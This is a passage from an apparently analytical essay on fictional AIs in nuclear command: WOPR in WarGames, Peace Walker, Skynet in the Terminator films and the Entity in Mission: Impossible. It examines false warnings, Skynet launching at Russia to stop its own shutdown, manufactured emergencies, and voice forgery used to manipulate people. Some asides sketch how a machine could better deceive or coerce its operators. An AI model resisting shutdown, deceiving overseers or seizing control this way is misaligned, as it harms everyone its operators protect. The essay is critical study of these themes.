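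Neither the first novel nor the film offers a way to stop Colossus. The film ends with Forbin vowing that he will "never" accept its rule, which Sci-fi Interfaces' *Report Card* (2019) compares to an ant defying a human with a can of insecticide. Forbin says the same in the novel, but Jones then repeats the word as a question. When the sequel opens five years later, a religious sect worships Colossus and regards Forbin as its apostle.

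## WarGames and Peace Walker, where a false attack is shown to the generals

The president in *Colossus* gives a machine control of the missiles and can't get it back. In two later works, John Badham's film *WarGames* (1983) and Hideo Kojima's video game *Metal Gear Solid: Peace Walker* (2010), commanders can still decide whether to fire, but a machine controls what they see. In both, American officers receive a *false warning*. They watch a Soviet nuclear attack that isn't happening and have a few minutes to decide how to respond. Both plots begin with somebody who doubts that people would really fire and builds a machine to make up for it.

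### The crews who wouldn't turn the key

*WarGames* opens with two Air Force officers starting their shift in a missile bunker hidden beneath a farmhouse. A warning light comes on by mistake, and they clear it by tapping it. Then a launch order arrives, and the two men must turn their keys together. The senior officer takes his hand off his key and whispers that he is sorry. His junior points a gun at him and shouts at him to turn the key.

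The order was a drill. At NORAD, computer specialist John McKittrick explains that many crews failed to launch because "they knew what it meant to turn the key". He wants to take people out of the launch procedure and hand it to a computer called WOPR (War Operation Plan Response). WOPR fights World War III as a game, day and night. It estimates how the Soviets would respond to each move, counts the dead and looks for ways "to improve the score". General Beringer, NORAD's commander, would rather keep his men in the bunkers, but McKittrick gets his way.

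McKittrick treats the refusals as a weakness in the men. Mandel, in *Is this a game, or is it real?*, points out that the crew in the opening scene don't know whether they are facing a war, an exercise or a malfunction. She thinks the senior officer, who knows that equipment fails, is less likely than his junior to trust his screens. The scene leaves open how much of his hesitation is doubt and how much is horror. If some of it is doubt, McKittrick has removed a safeguard against false orders as well as a weakness in deterrence. The men who refused were right in the sense that there was no war, but the Air Force still needs the Soviets to believe that the crews would fire if there were one.

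### A game that appears on NORAD's screens

David Lightman, a teenager in Seattle, wants to play a company's new video games before they go on sale. He has his computer dial phone numbers in Sunnyvale, California, and it reaches an unidentified machine with a list of games that runs from chess to "Global Thermonuclear War". David's friends tell him that programmers often leave themselves a secret password. He researches the life of Stephen Falken, an AI researcher whose name appears in one of the titles, and correctly guesses the password, "Joshua", the name of Falken's dead son.

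The machine, WOPR, suggests chess, but David insists on a nuclear war game, chooses the Soviet side and targets American cities. Officers at NORAD see the simulated Soviet missiles on their screens and think they are real. The attack stops when David breaks the connection, but WOPR keeps playing without him. It shows the officers Soviet bombers and submarines moving, and they raise the alert level. The FBI arrests David and takes him to NORAD, where he realises that WOPR is causing the alerts, but McKittrick thinks he is working for the Soviets and won't listen.

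In 1979 and 1980, NORAD officers had sensor data that contradicted their displays. In WarGames, the computer that simulates wars also controls the war room's displays, so an exercise and a real warning look the same. After the 1979 false alarm, NORAD adopted procedures that kept training tapes off its main system, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists.

### How Falken persuades the general

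David escapes and finds Falken, whom the world believes dead, living under another name on an island off Oregon. Falken thinks nuclear war is inevitable and has lost interest in preventing it, but David and his friend Jennifer persuade him to come to NORAD. When they arrive, WOPR is showing an all-out Soviet attack, with hundreds of missiles as well as bombers and submarines. Beringer believes the attack is real and is preparing to retaliate.

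Falken tells General Beringer that the screens show "a computer-enhanced hallucination". He asks why the Soviets would launch everything they have without provocation when they know America would destroy them in return. He reasons that if deterrence works, a sudden all-out attack is unlikely, and a fault in the warning system is a better explanation. Petrov dismissed a warning of five missiles partly because a real first strike would have been larger. WOPR's attack is too large to dismiss for that reason, so Falken questions the motive instead.

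His argument can't prove that the attack is fake. It would apply just as well to a genuine surprise attack, and an enemy who knew that American generals always accepted it could take advantage. But Falken only asks Beringer to wait until the first warheads are due to land. Beringer's choice looks like this:

| | The attack is real | The attack is fake |
|---|---|---|
| He fires now | Both countries suffer a nuclear attack | America starts a nuclear war by mistake |
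| He waits | America loses bases and silos, but its submarines can still retaliate | Nobody dies |

Waiting harms America only if the attack is real, and even then the country can still retaliate. Firing is a catastrophe if the attack is fake. Beringer therefore only has to think it reasonably likely that Falken is right, and to accept that the submarines are enough of a deterrent without the silos.

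Beringer agrees to wait. The screens show warheads exploding across the country, and his staff call three of the bases that should have been hit, in Alaska, North Dakota and Maine. People at all three answer, unharmed. As in Dick's story about the robots who forgot to fake their own radioactivity, the proof comes from a source the deceiver doesn't control. But it comes too late for a *launch under attack*, so Beringer has to give up that option before he knows whether he needs it.

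Long before the film, American strategists had studied whether to launch missiles in response to an ambiguous warning. In *An Ordinary Insanity* (2026), the former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg recalls working on this question as a young man at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force. He describes the decision as the highest-stakes gamble in history.

### The launch codes and a game of noughts and crosses

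Despite Beringer's decision, WOPR starts trying one launch code after another to fire the missiles itself, which moves the story from false warning to seizure. McKittrick's reform made this possible by removing the bunker crews, who could have refused to fire. The officers can't log in to call off the launch, and they can't switch WOPR off because the missiles will launch automatically if it stops working. This design, which engineers call fail-deadly, has the same purpose as the mountain around Colossus.

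David and Falken get WOPR to play noughts and crosses against itself. Two players who make no mistakes always draw, so it draws game after game. It finds the launch codes, but then runs through all its plans for nuclear war in the same way and finds that none has a winner. It decides that "the only winning move is not to play", gives up control of the missiles and offers Falken a game of chess.

This is a satisfying ending, but the comparison between noughts and crosses and nuclear war is shaky. Noughts and crosses is a zero-sum game, which means that whatever one player gains, the other loses, and a draw leaves both as they were. A nuclear war without a winner is different from a draw because both sides can lose almost everything.

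The comparison also hides a choice about scoring. The rules of noughts and crosses settle who has won, but no such rule exists for nuclear war. WOPR finds no winner in its simulated wars because of how it scores them. If its designers had defined victory as losing fewer people than the Soviets, some of those wars would have had a winner, and WOPR would have had a reason to launch. Falken complains in the film that the people in the war room believe in "acceptable losses", and a machine that scored wars by that standard might have reached a different conclusion.

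WOPR never learns that the missiles are real or that killing people would be wrong. It has a literal goal, to win the game, and it stops because it finds that it can't win.

The ending also returns the Air Force to its original problem. McKittrick had a machine replace men who might not fire, and the machine has now decided that firing is pointless. This helps if the main danger is a war started by accident. But McKittrick was worried about an enemy who attacks because he expects no reply, and WOPR's discovery does nothing to reduce that danger. Reducing one danger increases the other, because whatever makes retaliation more certain after a real attack also makes it more certain after a false one.

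### Whether a machine that can't tell a game from war deceives anyone

When David asks WOPR whether this is a game or real, it answers, "What's the difference?" Paul Edwards, one of the scholars Mandel discusses, compares the program to a child playing a game and writes that it has "neither comprehension of, nor stakes in, reality". If so, WOPR isn't lying, because a liar has to know the truth to hide it. WOPR is also open about its plans. When David asks whether it is still playing, it says yes and tells him when it expects to launch.

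However, WOPR responds to what happens, whereas a training tape plays the same attack whatever its audience does. WOPR chooses its moves, keeps playing after its opponent has left, and turns to the launch codes when the officers hold their fire. It behaves as though it needs real missiles to fly, and it comes very close to making the officers launch them.

But WOPR never tries to make the deception more convincing. It doesn't fake the calls from the bases or try to discredit Falken, as a machine would if it cared what the officers believed. Most likely, WOPR aims to win and fools people only as a side effect. The pictures on the screens are still a false warning, whatever WOPR intends, because they show the officers an attack that isn't happening. It is more doubtful that WOPR manipulates the officers, since it may not know that it is influencing anyone.

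Investigators trying to prevent the war would find no hostility or secret plan in WOPR, so they would do better to ask what it is trying to achieve and what it has access to.

Mandel thinks the film teaches viewers to treat a screen as evidence of what a program is doing, rather than as a picture of the world. She rejects the usual view that it warns people to keep games and reality apart. The lesson she describes would help Beringer, who can learn a good deal about WOPR from his screens but nothing about the Soviet Union. However, he can follow it only once he suspects the program, and he has little reason to until Falken arrives.

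### The real strategists behind Falken

*Falken's Maze* (Grasso, 2016) shows that Falken's fictional career draws on real Cold War research. While reading about Falken, David finds "Poker and Armageddon", a magazine article Falken wrote with McKittrick about bluffing in a nuclear standoff. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. John von Neumann worked on it in the 1920s and 1930s, and in 1944 he published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* with the economist Oskar Morgenstern.

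RAND's analysts then applied the theory to nuclear war. They came up with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. It fits an arms race much better than noughts and crosses does, because both sides can lose. Grasso also credits von Neumann and RAND with mutually assured destruction, the form of deterrence in which each side can destroy the other, and compares it to a stalemate in chess. Herman Kahn, another RAND analyst, argued in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) that the West could survive a nuclear war, and estimated the deaths, the cancers and the number of shelters the West would need. Grasso compares this to a large raise in poker, meant to show the other player that you aren't afraid to lose.

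Poker also describes McKittrick's problem with the crews. If they won't turn their keys, America has been bluffing without knowing it.

Mandel finds a more recent source in PD-59, a secret directive on nuclear strategy from President Carter. Its contents leaked to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* in 1980, and *Newsweek* wrote that the country was preparing to play "the global-risk game". Mandel thinks the directive treated nuclear war as something America could win. The passage she quotes is more cautious, calling for America to fight well enough to deny the enemy his aims and ensure that he lost more than he gained, which could simply be a way to deter him. But newspaper readers in 1980 read a lot about winning, and Falken's line about acceptable losses sounds like an answer to that.

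Schäfer argues in *Inventing Armageddon*, a thesis on apocalyptic films, that before 1945 writers rarely imagined technology ending the human race because no invention seemed powerful enough. In Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* (1826), for example, a plague kills nearly everyone. The atomic bomb changed this, and Schäfer treats *WarGames* as the point in the 1980s when the fear spread to computers.

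The screenwriters, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, started in 1979 with a story about a dying scientist and a clever, rebellious boy. In one draft, according to *WarGames* (2008), an oral history of the film from *Wired* magazine, the boy befriends "Uncle Ollie" by computer and later finds out that Ollie is a laser weapon in space. The writers also visited NORAD and met General James Hartinger, the commander who had reported on the 1979 false alarm, and they based Beringer on him. When they told Hartinger that their message was roughly that machines were taking over, he agreed, and said he slept well "knowing I'm in charge". In the film, Beringer nearly starts a war even though he is in charge, because WOPR controls what he sees.

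### Peace Walker, a weapon that would always retaliate

*Peace Walker* takes place in Central America in 1974. Its hero, Snake, is a former American soldier who runs a private army from a base in the Caribbean. Rebillard (2024), citing the Japanese studies scholar Rachael Hutchinson, traces the direction of the *Metal Gear* series partly to Kojima's interest in film and his family's stories of the atomic attacks.

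The villain of *Peace Walker* is Hot Coldman, the CIA's station chief for the region. I Choose to Stand's *Retrospective*, a detailed review of the game, explains that he worries an enemy might strike first if it expects people to hesitate before retaliating. He therefore wants a machine that would retaliate every time. The same worry could make a president want Colossus.

Coldman mentions a Soviet submarine officer who refused to fire on an American destroyer during the Cuban missile crisis and was later called a hero. According to Metal Gear Wiki, he means Vasily Arkhipov, a real naval officer. Coldman sees Arkhipov's refusal as the flaw he needs to fix, though most people would take it as a reason to keep humans involved.

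Coldman's solution is Peace Walker, a walking tank that carries nuclear missiles and, unlike a silo, can keep moving. Its AI chooses targets for retaliation after an attack on the United States. According to Giant Bomb, a video game website, Coldman believes an AI would make this choice without bias.

Coldman plans to demonstrate his deterrent, whereas the Soviets in *Dr. Strangelove* keep theirs secret. He wants Peace Walker to fire a real nuclear missile at Snake's base while the American president is in Vladivostok for arms talks. Huey Emmerich, one of the weapon's designers, joined the project because Coldman told him it would end the use of nuclear weapons. When Huey objects to the launch, Coldman pushes him and his wheelchair down a flight of stairs.

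Peace Walker is supposed to fire only after an attack, and nobody is attacking. Coldman therefore deceives his own machine for the demonstration, which makes the AI the first in the game to be fooled by a false warning. According to Fandom's *The Boss AI*, Dr Strangelove, the scientist who built the AI, gives it false missile tracks so that it will pick Snake's base as its target.

Coldman wanted a machine because people might not respond to a real attack. He should worry more that it will also respond to an invented one, since anyone who controls its data can make it fire. His Soviet ally, a KGB agent called Zadornov, soon proves this when he shoots Coldman and forces Strangelove to change the target to Cuba, so that Latin America will blame the United States.

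### The officers who press on

Nicaraguan rebels capture Zadornov before he can launch, but Coldman is still alive, with the controls in a briefcase handcuffed to his wrist. He enters the code, and Peace Walker prepares to fire at Cuba and begins sending NORAD false data showing a Soviet attack on the United States. Only Coldman knows the code to stop it, and he dies without revealing it.

He means this as a last test of his theory, and he expects the Americans to hold their fire. If they do, he has shown that people don't retaliate, which supports his case for Peace Walker. But if they fire, millions will die in a war that proves his weapon was unnecessary, because people were already reliable enough to deter an enemy. According to Metal Gear Wiki, he hardly minds which happens, since he will be dead by then.

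Snake damages Peace Walker enough to stop the launch, but the false data keeps coming. Huey taps into NORAD's communications and hears officers preparing to retaliate against the Soviet Union and go to DEFCON 2, the second-highest of the five US military alert levels. According to Air & Space's *These are the steps to follow right before you hear "Incoming!"*, no worldwide alert has gone beyond level 3, although Strategic Air Command reached level 2 during the Cuban missile crisis. With the president and most of his cabinet at the arms talks, the senior person on the line is the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He and his colleagues act as if the decision to retaliate were theirs, although the real Chairman can only advise.

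Snake reaches the Chairman and tells him that the missiles on his radar don't exist. The Chairman asks how Snake knows. He says that if Snake is lying, they have ten minutes to live, and more Americans will die unless they retaliate. Snake says that a CIA station chief planned the deception. The Chairman asks to speak to the station chief, but Snake can only give his name, because the man is dead. The Chairman believes Snake because of his reputation as a soldier, but the other officers are not convinced, and they overpower the Chairman and go ahead with the strike.

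The officers have good reason to be suspicious. If the Soviets really had attacked, they would benefit greatly from a stranger telling the Pentagon to ignore its radar. But the officers' case for firing at once is poor. Retaliation can't stop missiles that are already in the air, so it would save American lives only if it destroyed weapons the Soviets hadn't yet launched. Retaliating would also mean attacking the country their own president was visiting.

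In the end, the AI stops the war. Strangelove had modelled it on The Boss, Snake's dead mentor, who had accepted disgrace and death on a mission for her country. Snake pulls out its memory boards, but a second computer, which controls the machine's movements, takes over the transmission. Peace Walker stands up, begins to sing in The Boss's voice, walks into Lake Nicaragua and floods itself. According to I Choose to Stand, peace symbols replace the missile data, and the officers call off the strike at the last second.

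The game doesn't really explain this, and Fandom says only that The Boss's personality "somehow" revived itself in the second computer. Its return is a fitting way for Coldman's plan to fail, because he wanted to remove human character from the decision to retaliate and his own scientist had put it back.

### Why one general waits and the others don't

Beringer is willing to act against what his screens show, but the officers in *Peace Walker* ignore Snake, overrule their own Chairman and stop only when the data changes. They are lucky that the AI sends them the truth at the end, because they would presumably have believed another lie.

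Falken has several advantages over Snake. He created the program, so he can speak with authority about what it might do, and he is in the room with Beringer, the man he needs to persuade. He also proposes something Beringer can check. Snake is on the telephone, his witness is dead, and he asks the officers to take his word. He might have done better to tell them to wait for the first explosion, or to call a base that their radar showed as destroyed. Beringer's staff also support him once he decides to wait, whereas Snake persuades the Chairman, the most senior person in the room, but the Chairman can't persuade his colleagues.

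The two stories also differ about whether people would fire. McKittrick has evidence that the crews who turn the keys might not. Coldman makes a similar claim about leaders, and he is wrong. Both stories could be right about the people they describe, because ordering a strike from headquarters may be easier than launching the missile. If so, McKittrick removed the people most likely to refuse.

Neither machine intends to fool the generals. WOPR is trying to win a game, and Peace Walker passes on data that a human forged, then destroys itself to stop the transmission. A machine that wanted a war would have to prepare for someone asking the general to wait, which neither machine tries to do. It could cut the telephone lines to the bases or answer the calls itself.

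## The Terminator films, in which Skynet uses the enemy's retaliation

General Beringer could check whether the attack on his screens was real by telephoning the bases it had supposedly destroyed. A call wouldn't help against Skynet, the American defence computer in the *Terminator* films, because Skynet fires real missiles. It also wants most people dead, which is why it comes up so often in arguments about military AI. But the films give different accounts of why and how it goes to war.

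In James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984), Skynet uses the weapons it controls. In Cameron's *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), it relies on Russia to fire back. It tricks an American commander only in Jonathan Mostow's *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003), where he thinks he is getting rid of a computer virus.

### A machine that sees everyone as a threat

In the first film, Skynet has killed most of humanity, but by 2029 the survivors are defeating it. It sends a cyborg, the Terminator, back to 1984 to kill Sarah Connor, whose son John will lead the resistance. The resistance sends a soldier, Kyle Reese, to protect her. When the police arrest Reese, a psychologist asks him why Skynet didn't just kill John. According to Filmsite's *The Terminator (1984)*, a detailed synopsis, Reese answers that the resistance had already won, so Skynet "had to wipe out his entire existence".

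Cameron changed the machine's motive while he was writing. In *Terminator*, a prose outline of the story, Cameron (1982) gives the computer control of bombers and missiles armed with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The computer considers humans obsolete and decides to be done with "the folly that was Man" and create real order. It acts out of contempt rather than fear, since nobody is threatening it. It turns both sides' weapons on the people who made them, though Cameron doesn't explain how it gains control of the enemy's.

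By April 1983, Skynet's motive had changed from contempt to fear. In a draft of the script from that month, reproduced on the website Movie script stuff, Reese says the computer "saw all people as a threat, not just the ones on the other side" and chose extermination in a microsecond. A defence computer's job is to look for threats, so Skynet is still doing that job, but it now counts everyone as an enemy. Reese never says what people had done to threaten it, and he doesn't mention the attempt to switch Skynet off that later summaries of the film often add.

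Reese isn't a very good witness, because he was born after the war and introduces the story of Skynet's awakening with "They say". He also says the survivors didn't know who had started the war. But he is clear that the military had connected Skynet to everything and trusted it to run it all, much as the president trusts Colossus. Skynet could therefore start a war without persuading anyone.

### Why Skynet fires at Russia

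In *Terminator 2*, the resistance reprograms a captured Terminator and sends it back to protect John as a boy. It tells him and Sarah how the war will begin. Cyberdyne, a computer company, equips America's stealth bombers to fly without crews, and they perform perfectly. Congress then funds Skynet, which goes online on 4 August 1997 and takes human decisions out of strategic defence. On 29 August it becomes self-aware. "In a panic, they try to pull the plug," the Terminator says, and Skynet launches its missiles at Russia. John asks why, since the Russians are friends now. The Terminator replies that Skynet "knows the Russian counter-attack will eliminate its enemies over here".

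This is *provoked retaliation*. It is also a *catalytic war*, although the third party that sets it off is one side's own defence computer. Skynet controls American missiles, but the people trying to switch it off are Americans too. By firing at Russia, it brings a second arsenal into the war and devastates both countries. For this to work, Skynet has to predict several things about Russia's leaders:

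1. They will believe the attack is real. This is a safe prediction, because it is real, and their satellites and radars will agree.
2. They will blame the American government, or won't care whether it gave the order.
3. They will still have weapons to fire. This depends on where Skynet aims. An ordinary war plan would hit Russian silos and command posts, which would weaken the counterattack Skynet needs.
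4. They will retaliate on a huge scale, instead of waiting for an explanation or making a limited reply.
5. They will hit Skynet's enemies without destroying Skynet. This is a gamble, because it was built for Strategic Air Command and NORAD, which would be among the first targets.

Deterrence makes the Russians predictable because they have spent decades convincing their rivals that they would retaliate. They can't promise to investigate before retaliating, because any attacker could then claim that the launch was an accident. An American president who called Moscow and blamed a computer would be telling the truth, but a president who had ordered the attack might say the same. In *Fail-Safe*, the president has to destroy New York to convince the Soviets that the bombing of Moscow was a mistake.

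Deterrence also depends on the attacker not wanting to be hit back. Skynet wants the enemy to retaliate, so it can learn from the threat that restrains Washington how to get Washington destroyed.

The Russians might still hold their fire. Falken asked Beringer why the Soviets would attack without provocation, and a Russian general could ask the same about a friendly America. But Beringer learned that his bases were intact, while the Russians would soon learn that their cities had been destroyed. After that, they would hold back only if they were extraordinarily trusting.

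The plan's biggest weakness is its timing. Even if the Russians fired as soon as they detected the launch, their land-based missiles would take about half an hour to reach America. If they waited for the first explosions, as Pavel Podvig thinks the Soviet leadership would have done, Skynet's operators would have about an hour. Missiles from submarines near the coast could arrive sooner, but the operators would probably still have time to finish shutting Skynet down. Retaliation could kill people who might threaten Skynet later, but Skynet needs some other way to survive until the missiles arrive.

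A threat would have been quicker. If Skynet had threatened to start a nuclear war unless its operators left it alone, they might have backed off, as the governments do in *Colossus*. The Terminator mentions no such warning in its account.

### The shutdown that starts the war

Unlike Colossus, Skynet apparently has an off switch, but its operators try to use it only after they have given it control of the missiles and it has learned enough to understand what they are doing. Each side then has reason to act first, because the operators fear what Skynet might do if they leave it running, and Skynet fears what they will do if it waits. Two nuclear states that each expect the other to attack are in much the same position, and a pre-emptive strike can look like self-defence to whoever makes it.

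Sarah describes what happens next as "Skynet fights back". On this reading, the machine acts in self-defence, although it kills billions of people who had nothing to do with the shutdown. Attacking everyone makes more sense if Skynet expects any survivor to try to shut it down again. That would also explain what Reese said in the first film. Once its own operators have tried to switch it off, Skynet has a reason to see Americans as a threat as well as Russians.

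The Conversation's *Terminator 2 in 3D reminds us what we've still to learn about AI and robotics* suggests another explanation. Skynet may have been following its designers' instruction to defend against all attacks. The war would then result from a *literal goal*, with the shutdown counting as one more attack. This fits the timing of the launch, but a machine built to protect Americans would fail by bringing Russian warheads down on them. The explanation works only if the designers told Skynet to protect itself or its network and did not tell it to protect people.

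### The general who switches Skynet on

In *Terminator 3*, Skynet gets the military to activate it, and it attacks before anyone tries to shut it down. The Connors' raid on Cyberdyne in the second film only delayed the war, and Cyber Research Systems, which develops autonomous weapons for the military, is now building Skynet under Lieutenant General Robert Brewster. A computer virus is spreading through servers around the world, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wants Brewster to use Skynet to remove it.

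Brewster warns the Chairman that connecting Skynet to the military's systems would put it in control of the armed forces. The Chairman asks whether Brewster would control Skynet, and Brewster says he would. He doesn't know that the virus is Skynet, which has already spread across the internet. When he activates Skynet, it uses the company's robots to kill the staff, and later that day it launches the missiles.

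This is a manufactured emergency, in which the machine causes a problem and then appears to be the only remedy. It differs from a *false warning* because the problem is real. Brewster's staff could inspect the servers and confirm that they were infected. Brewster is wrong about who is responsible, as are the Russian leaders who think Washington has attacked them. Skynet also controls how bad the emergency gets. If Brewster hesitates, it can spread the virus further, which strengthens the Chairman's case for using Skynet.

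Brewster still has more ways to investigate than a president facing a missile warning. His engineers could have compared the virus's code with Skynet's and searched for signs that Skynet had been communicating with computers outside the project. They could also have tested Skynet on an isolated copy of an infected network, although a machine willing to delay its attack might have passed by removing the virus as promised.

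Brewster's safest option was to disconnect the nuclear weapons before activating Skynet, then let it clean everything else. He could have done this without finding out where the virus came from, and Skynet didn't need to be able to launch missiles to remove a virus. Brewster even knew of a place that worked without modern networks, an old command bunker in the Sierra Nevada called Crystal Peak. As he lies dying, he sends his daughter Kate and John Connor there. They expect to find and destroy Skynet's core, but Skynet has no core, and Brewster only wanted to keep them safe.

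This is the series' clearest case of a machine manipulating a commander, but Brewster agrees only to give Skynet more control, and Skynet then seizes the power to start a war. A leader who would never order a nuclear attack might still agree to give a machine more control.

In *Terminator Salvation* (2009), set years after the nuclear war, Skynet tricks the resistance by leaking a signal that supposedly shuts down its machines. The resistance's commander, General Ashdown, plans an offensive around the signal, but it leads one of Skynet's aircraft to his submarine, and the resulting attack kills him and his staff. This *fabricated intelligence* works because Ashdown wants to shut Skynet down as badly as its first operators did.

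### Contempt, fear and self-defence

Viewers who remember Skynet as hating humanity may be thinking of an older story. Harlan Ellison believed that *The Terminator* drew on his "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which a computer that loathes people starts a nuclear war. According to *Terminator vs. Terminator* (Brians, 1995), Cameron acknowledged some debt to Ellison under threat of a lawsuit, but *The Terminator* has much more in common with the film of *Colossus*. Neither Reese nor the reprogrammed Terminator describes Skynet as hating anyone. Reese talks about a threat, and a machine can classify people as a threat without feeling anything.

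*Terminator 3* makes self-defence, the most sympathetic motive, harder to believe. The fan-written wiki TV Tropes points out that this Skynet plans from the start to exterminate an unsuspecting humanity. It may fear a future shutdown, but nobody has tried to shut it down. The military does unknowingly order Skynet to delete itself by telling it to remove the virus, but Skynet created that danger, so it was hardly provoked.

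In *Terminator Genisys* (2015), Skynet again shows some contempt for humanity, which it says only "pays lip service to peace." It also calls its own existence inevitable. It gains power in a new way, as an operating system that connects people's devices and that many people welcome.

Skynet's motive affects what could have prevented the war. If Skynet is defending itself, its operators might have avoided war by leaving it alone, or by disarming it before trying to shut it down. If it despises people, leaving it alone would only have given it more time to prepare. The operators would have had trouble telling which motive it had. Whether a wish to survive would lead a real machine to start a nuclear war is a separate question.

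### Paul Brians and the weapons with minds of their own

Brians, a professor of English who studied nuclear war in fiction, was angry when he first saw *The Terminator*, with a young audience that cheered for the machine that had come to ensure their extinction. He thought the film treated nuclear war as inevitable and offered no hope except learning to fight in the ruins. He connects this with a wider American fatalism, in which people treat nuclear war like their own death, as something that will happen whatever they do. He thinks *Dr. Strangelove* appeals to the same feeling, because if the leaders are mad and nothing can stop them, nobody else has to do anything.

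He prefers *Terminator 2* because its heroes try to prevent the war, but he thinks its comic, video-game violence undercuts Sarah's horrifying visions of a nuclear attack. He also objects to the idea that destroying one scientist's work could save the world, since the Soviet Union built its own atomic bomb and nobody can uninvent the weapon.

He mainly objects that both films give nuclear weapons a mind of their own, when "nuclear weapons don't cause nuclear wars: people do". He would rather blame the politicians who hold the world hostage and the voters who elect them.

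In an interview that Brians quotes, Cameron defends his approach by saying that most people would never choose to think about nuclear war, so he wanted to "sugar-coat it with a big epic action thriller". The film-makers studied footage of real bomb tests, and Brians calls the explosion in *Terminator 2* the most accurate in any film up to then. Brians also accepts that Skynet is a powerful metaphor for the danger that nuclear weapons pose to the countries that own them.

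Brians's main complaint fits the first film better than the second. In the Terminator's account of the war, people make most of the important decisions. Congress pays for Skynet, the military removes human control, and Skynet can use Russia's retaliation because two governments built their security on the threat of it. Brians is right, though, that the heroes do nothing about these decisions. They blow up a laboratory, but nobody tries to stop the funding bill or asks why two friendly countries still have so many missiles aimed at each other.

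*Terminator 3*, which came out after Brians wrote his essay, addresses his point about the scientist. Destroying Cyberdyne's work doesn't save the world, because another developer obtains its patents and carries on. In *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019), Skynet never exists, but the military builds a different AI, Legion, which also turns on people. These plots are more realistic about how inventions happen, but *Terminator 3* also brings back the fatalism, since John concludes that nobody could ever have stopped the war. In his review of *Terminator 3*, Roger Ebert found the ending perfunctory and complained that the film focuses so much on its few characters that "the planet is merely a backdrop". As the missiles launch, John and Kate are safe in the bunker, answering radio calls from frightened people who want to know who is in charge.

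## Mission: Impossible, in which the Entity forces a president to choose

In *Terminator 3*, Skynet tricks one general with a computer virus. The Entity, the rogue AI in the two latest *Mission: Impossible* films, can imitate any voice and alter any digital picture, so anyone who relies on a screen or a radio may be responding to a fake. It can also take over nuclear weapons. In the second film, *The Final Reckoning* (2025), an American president has minutes to decide whether to fire her country's nuclear weapons before the Entity seizes them. Christopher McQuarrie directed both films, and President Biden watched the first, *Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023). Tom Cruise plays Ethan Hunt, who works for a secret American organisation, the Impossible Missions Force.

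### The submarine that sank itself

*Dead Reckoning* opens aboard the Sevastopol, a Russian stealth submarine on its first mission. The Entity fakes a hostile submarine on the sonar, and the crew fire a torpedo at it. Then the contact vanishes, and the torpedo turns round and sinks the Sevastopol, killing everyone aboard.

This is a *false warning* on the scale of a single ship, and a submarine is an ideal place for one. NORAD's officers could compare their screens with the satellites and radars, and General Beringer could telephone his bases. A submerged crew has little except sonar, and calling for help may give away its position, so the Entity only had to fake one instrument. It also had to control the torpedo, because a torpedo fired at nothing wouldn't have killed anyone.

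Denlinger, the US Director of National Intelligence, later reveals that the Entity began as an American cyber weapon. Its makers meant it to sabotage the Sevastopol as a test, but it went rogue. Its original source code is still in a locked chamber in the wreck, and whoever has the code can control or destroy the Entity. Most of the first film is a chase for the two halves of the key to the chamber.

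### When any message could be a fake

The Entity has broken into the world's intelligence networks and spent years collecting people's secrets. American intelligence chiefs warn Denlinger that it can "beguile, blackmail, bribe, or be anyone it wants", according to MovieQuotesandMore's *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One Quotes*.

The Entity's most damaging forgery in the film is simple. In Venice, Hunt is trying to reach two women whom the assassin Gabriel, the Entity's human agent, has threatened to kill. His colleague Benji Dunn guides him by radio until the Entity cuts in with a copy of Benji's voice and sends him into a fight with another of Gabriel's people. Gabriel kills one of the women, Ilsa Faust. The forgery works because Hunt is in a hurry, trusts Benji, and has no other way to find out where to go.

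The Entity also studies the people it deceives. At Abu Dhabi airport, Benji has to disarm a bomb by answering questions, including whether he is afraid of death and what matters most to him. When he lies about being afraid, the bomb rejects his answer. Luther Stickell, the team's hacker, realises that they are taking a psychological test and that every answer tells the Entity more about them.

Luther later suggests that the Entity can steer people without lying to them. He thinks it wanted Gabriel to kill someone Hunt loved so that Hunt would come after him in a rage. If Hunt dies in the fight, the Entity is rid of him, and if he kills Gabriel, he loses the man who could tell him what the key opens. Either way, Hunt would be acting on true beliefs and real grief, but the Entity would still have manipulated him by arranging the situation. Luther is guessing, though, and his theory has the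 same weakness as Susan Calvin's account of Asimov's Machines, since almost anything that happens will seem to confirm it.

One response to the Entity is to stop using digital equipment. The Conversation's review, *Mission Impossible: Dead Reckoning*, notes that the team has to rediscover physical archives and analogue communications. In the second film, the American president, Erika Sloane, sends Hunt a message on a VHS tape. A tape is hard for the Entity to intercept, but it doesn't prove who made the recording.

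When Sloane needs Admiral Neely to trust Hunt, she sends her a note with only a date on it, 22 May 1996. According to GamesRadar+'s *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning ending explained*, both women lost someone close to them on a mission that day, so Neely knows the request is genuine. The date works as a password they never had to agree on. The Entity could have forged the note if it had worked out from old records what the day meant to them both, which seems possible given how many government files it has read.

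Most governments want to control the Entity, not destroy it. Kittridge, the director of the CIA, tells Hunt that whoever controls it "controls the truth", and he wants that to be the United States. Control of the Entity would let a state forge any evidence and detect everyone else's forgeries, which would give it an enormous advantage over its rivals. Hunt threatens the Entity because he wants to destroy it, and this also puts him in the way of his own government.

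### The people who work for it

By the start of *The Final Reckoning*, two months later, the world knows about the Entity, and governments have declared martial law. The Entity has also attracted a cult whose members believe it will rebuild civilisation after an apocalypse, according to Fandom's *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning*. People's World's *'Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning' review* says the cult has members in power hierarchies around the world. One member, a diver on the American submarine that carries Hunt to the wreck, tries to kill Hunt. Another is one of the president's bodyguards.

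Colossus also needed people to do what it couldn't, but it got their help by threatening cities, whereas the Entity's followers volunteer. Denlinger is also a volunteer in his way, though he isn't a believer. In the first film, he offers Gabriel an alliance with the Entity to run a new superstate "for the greater good" because he thinks he can use the Entity. Gabriel kills him because he knows too much.

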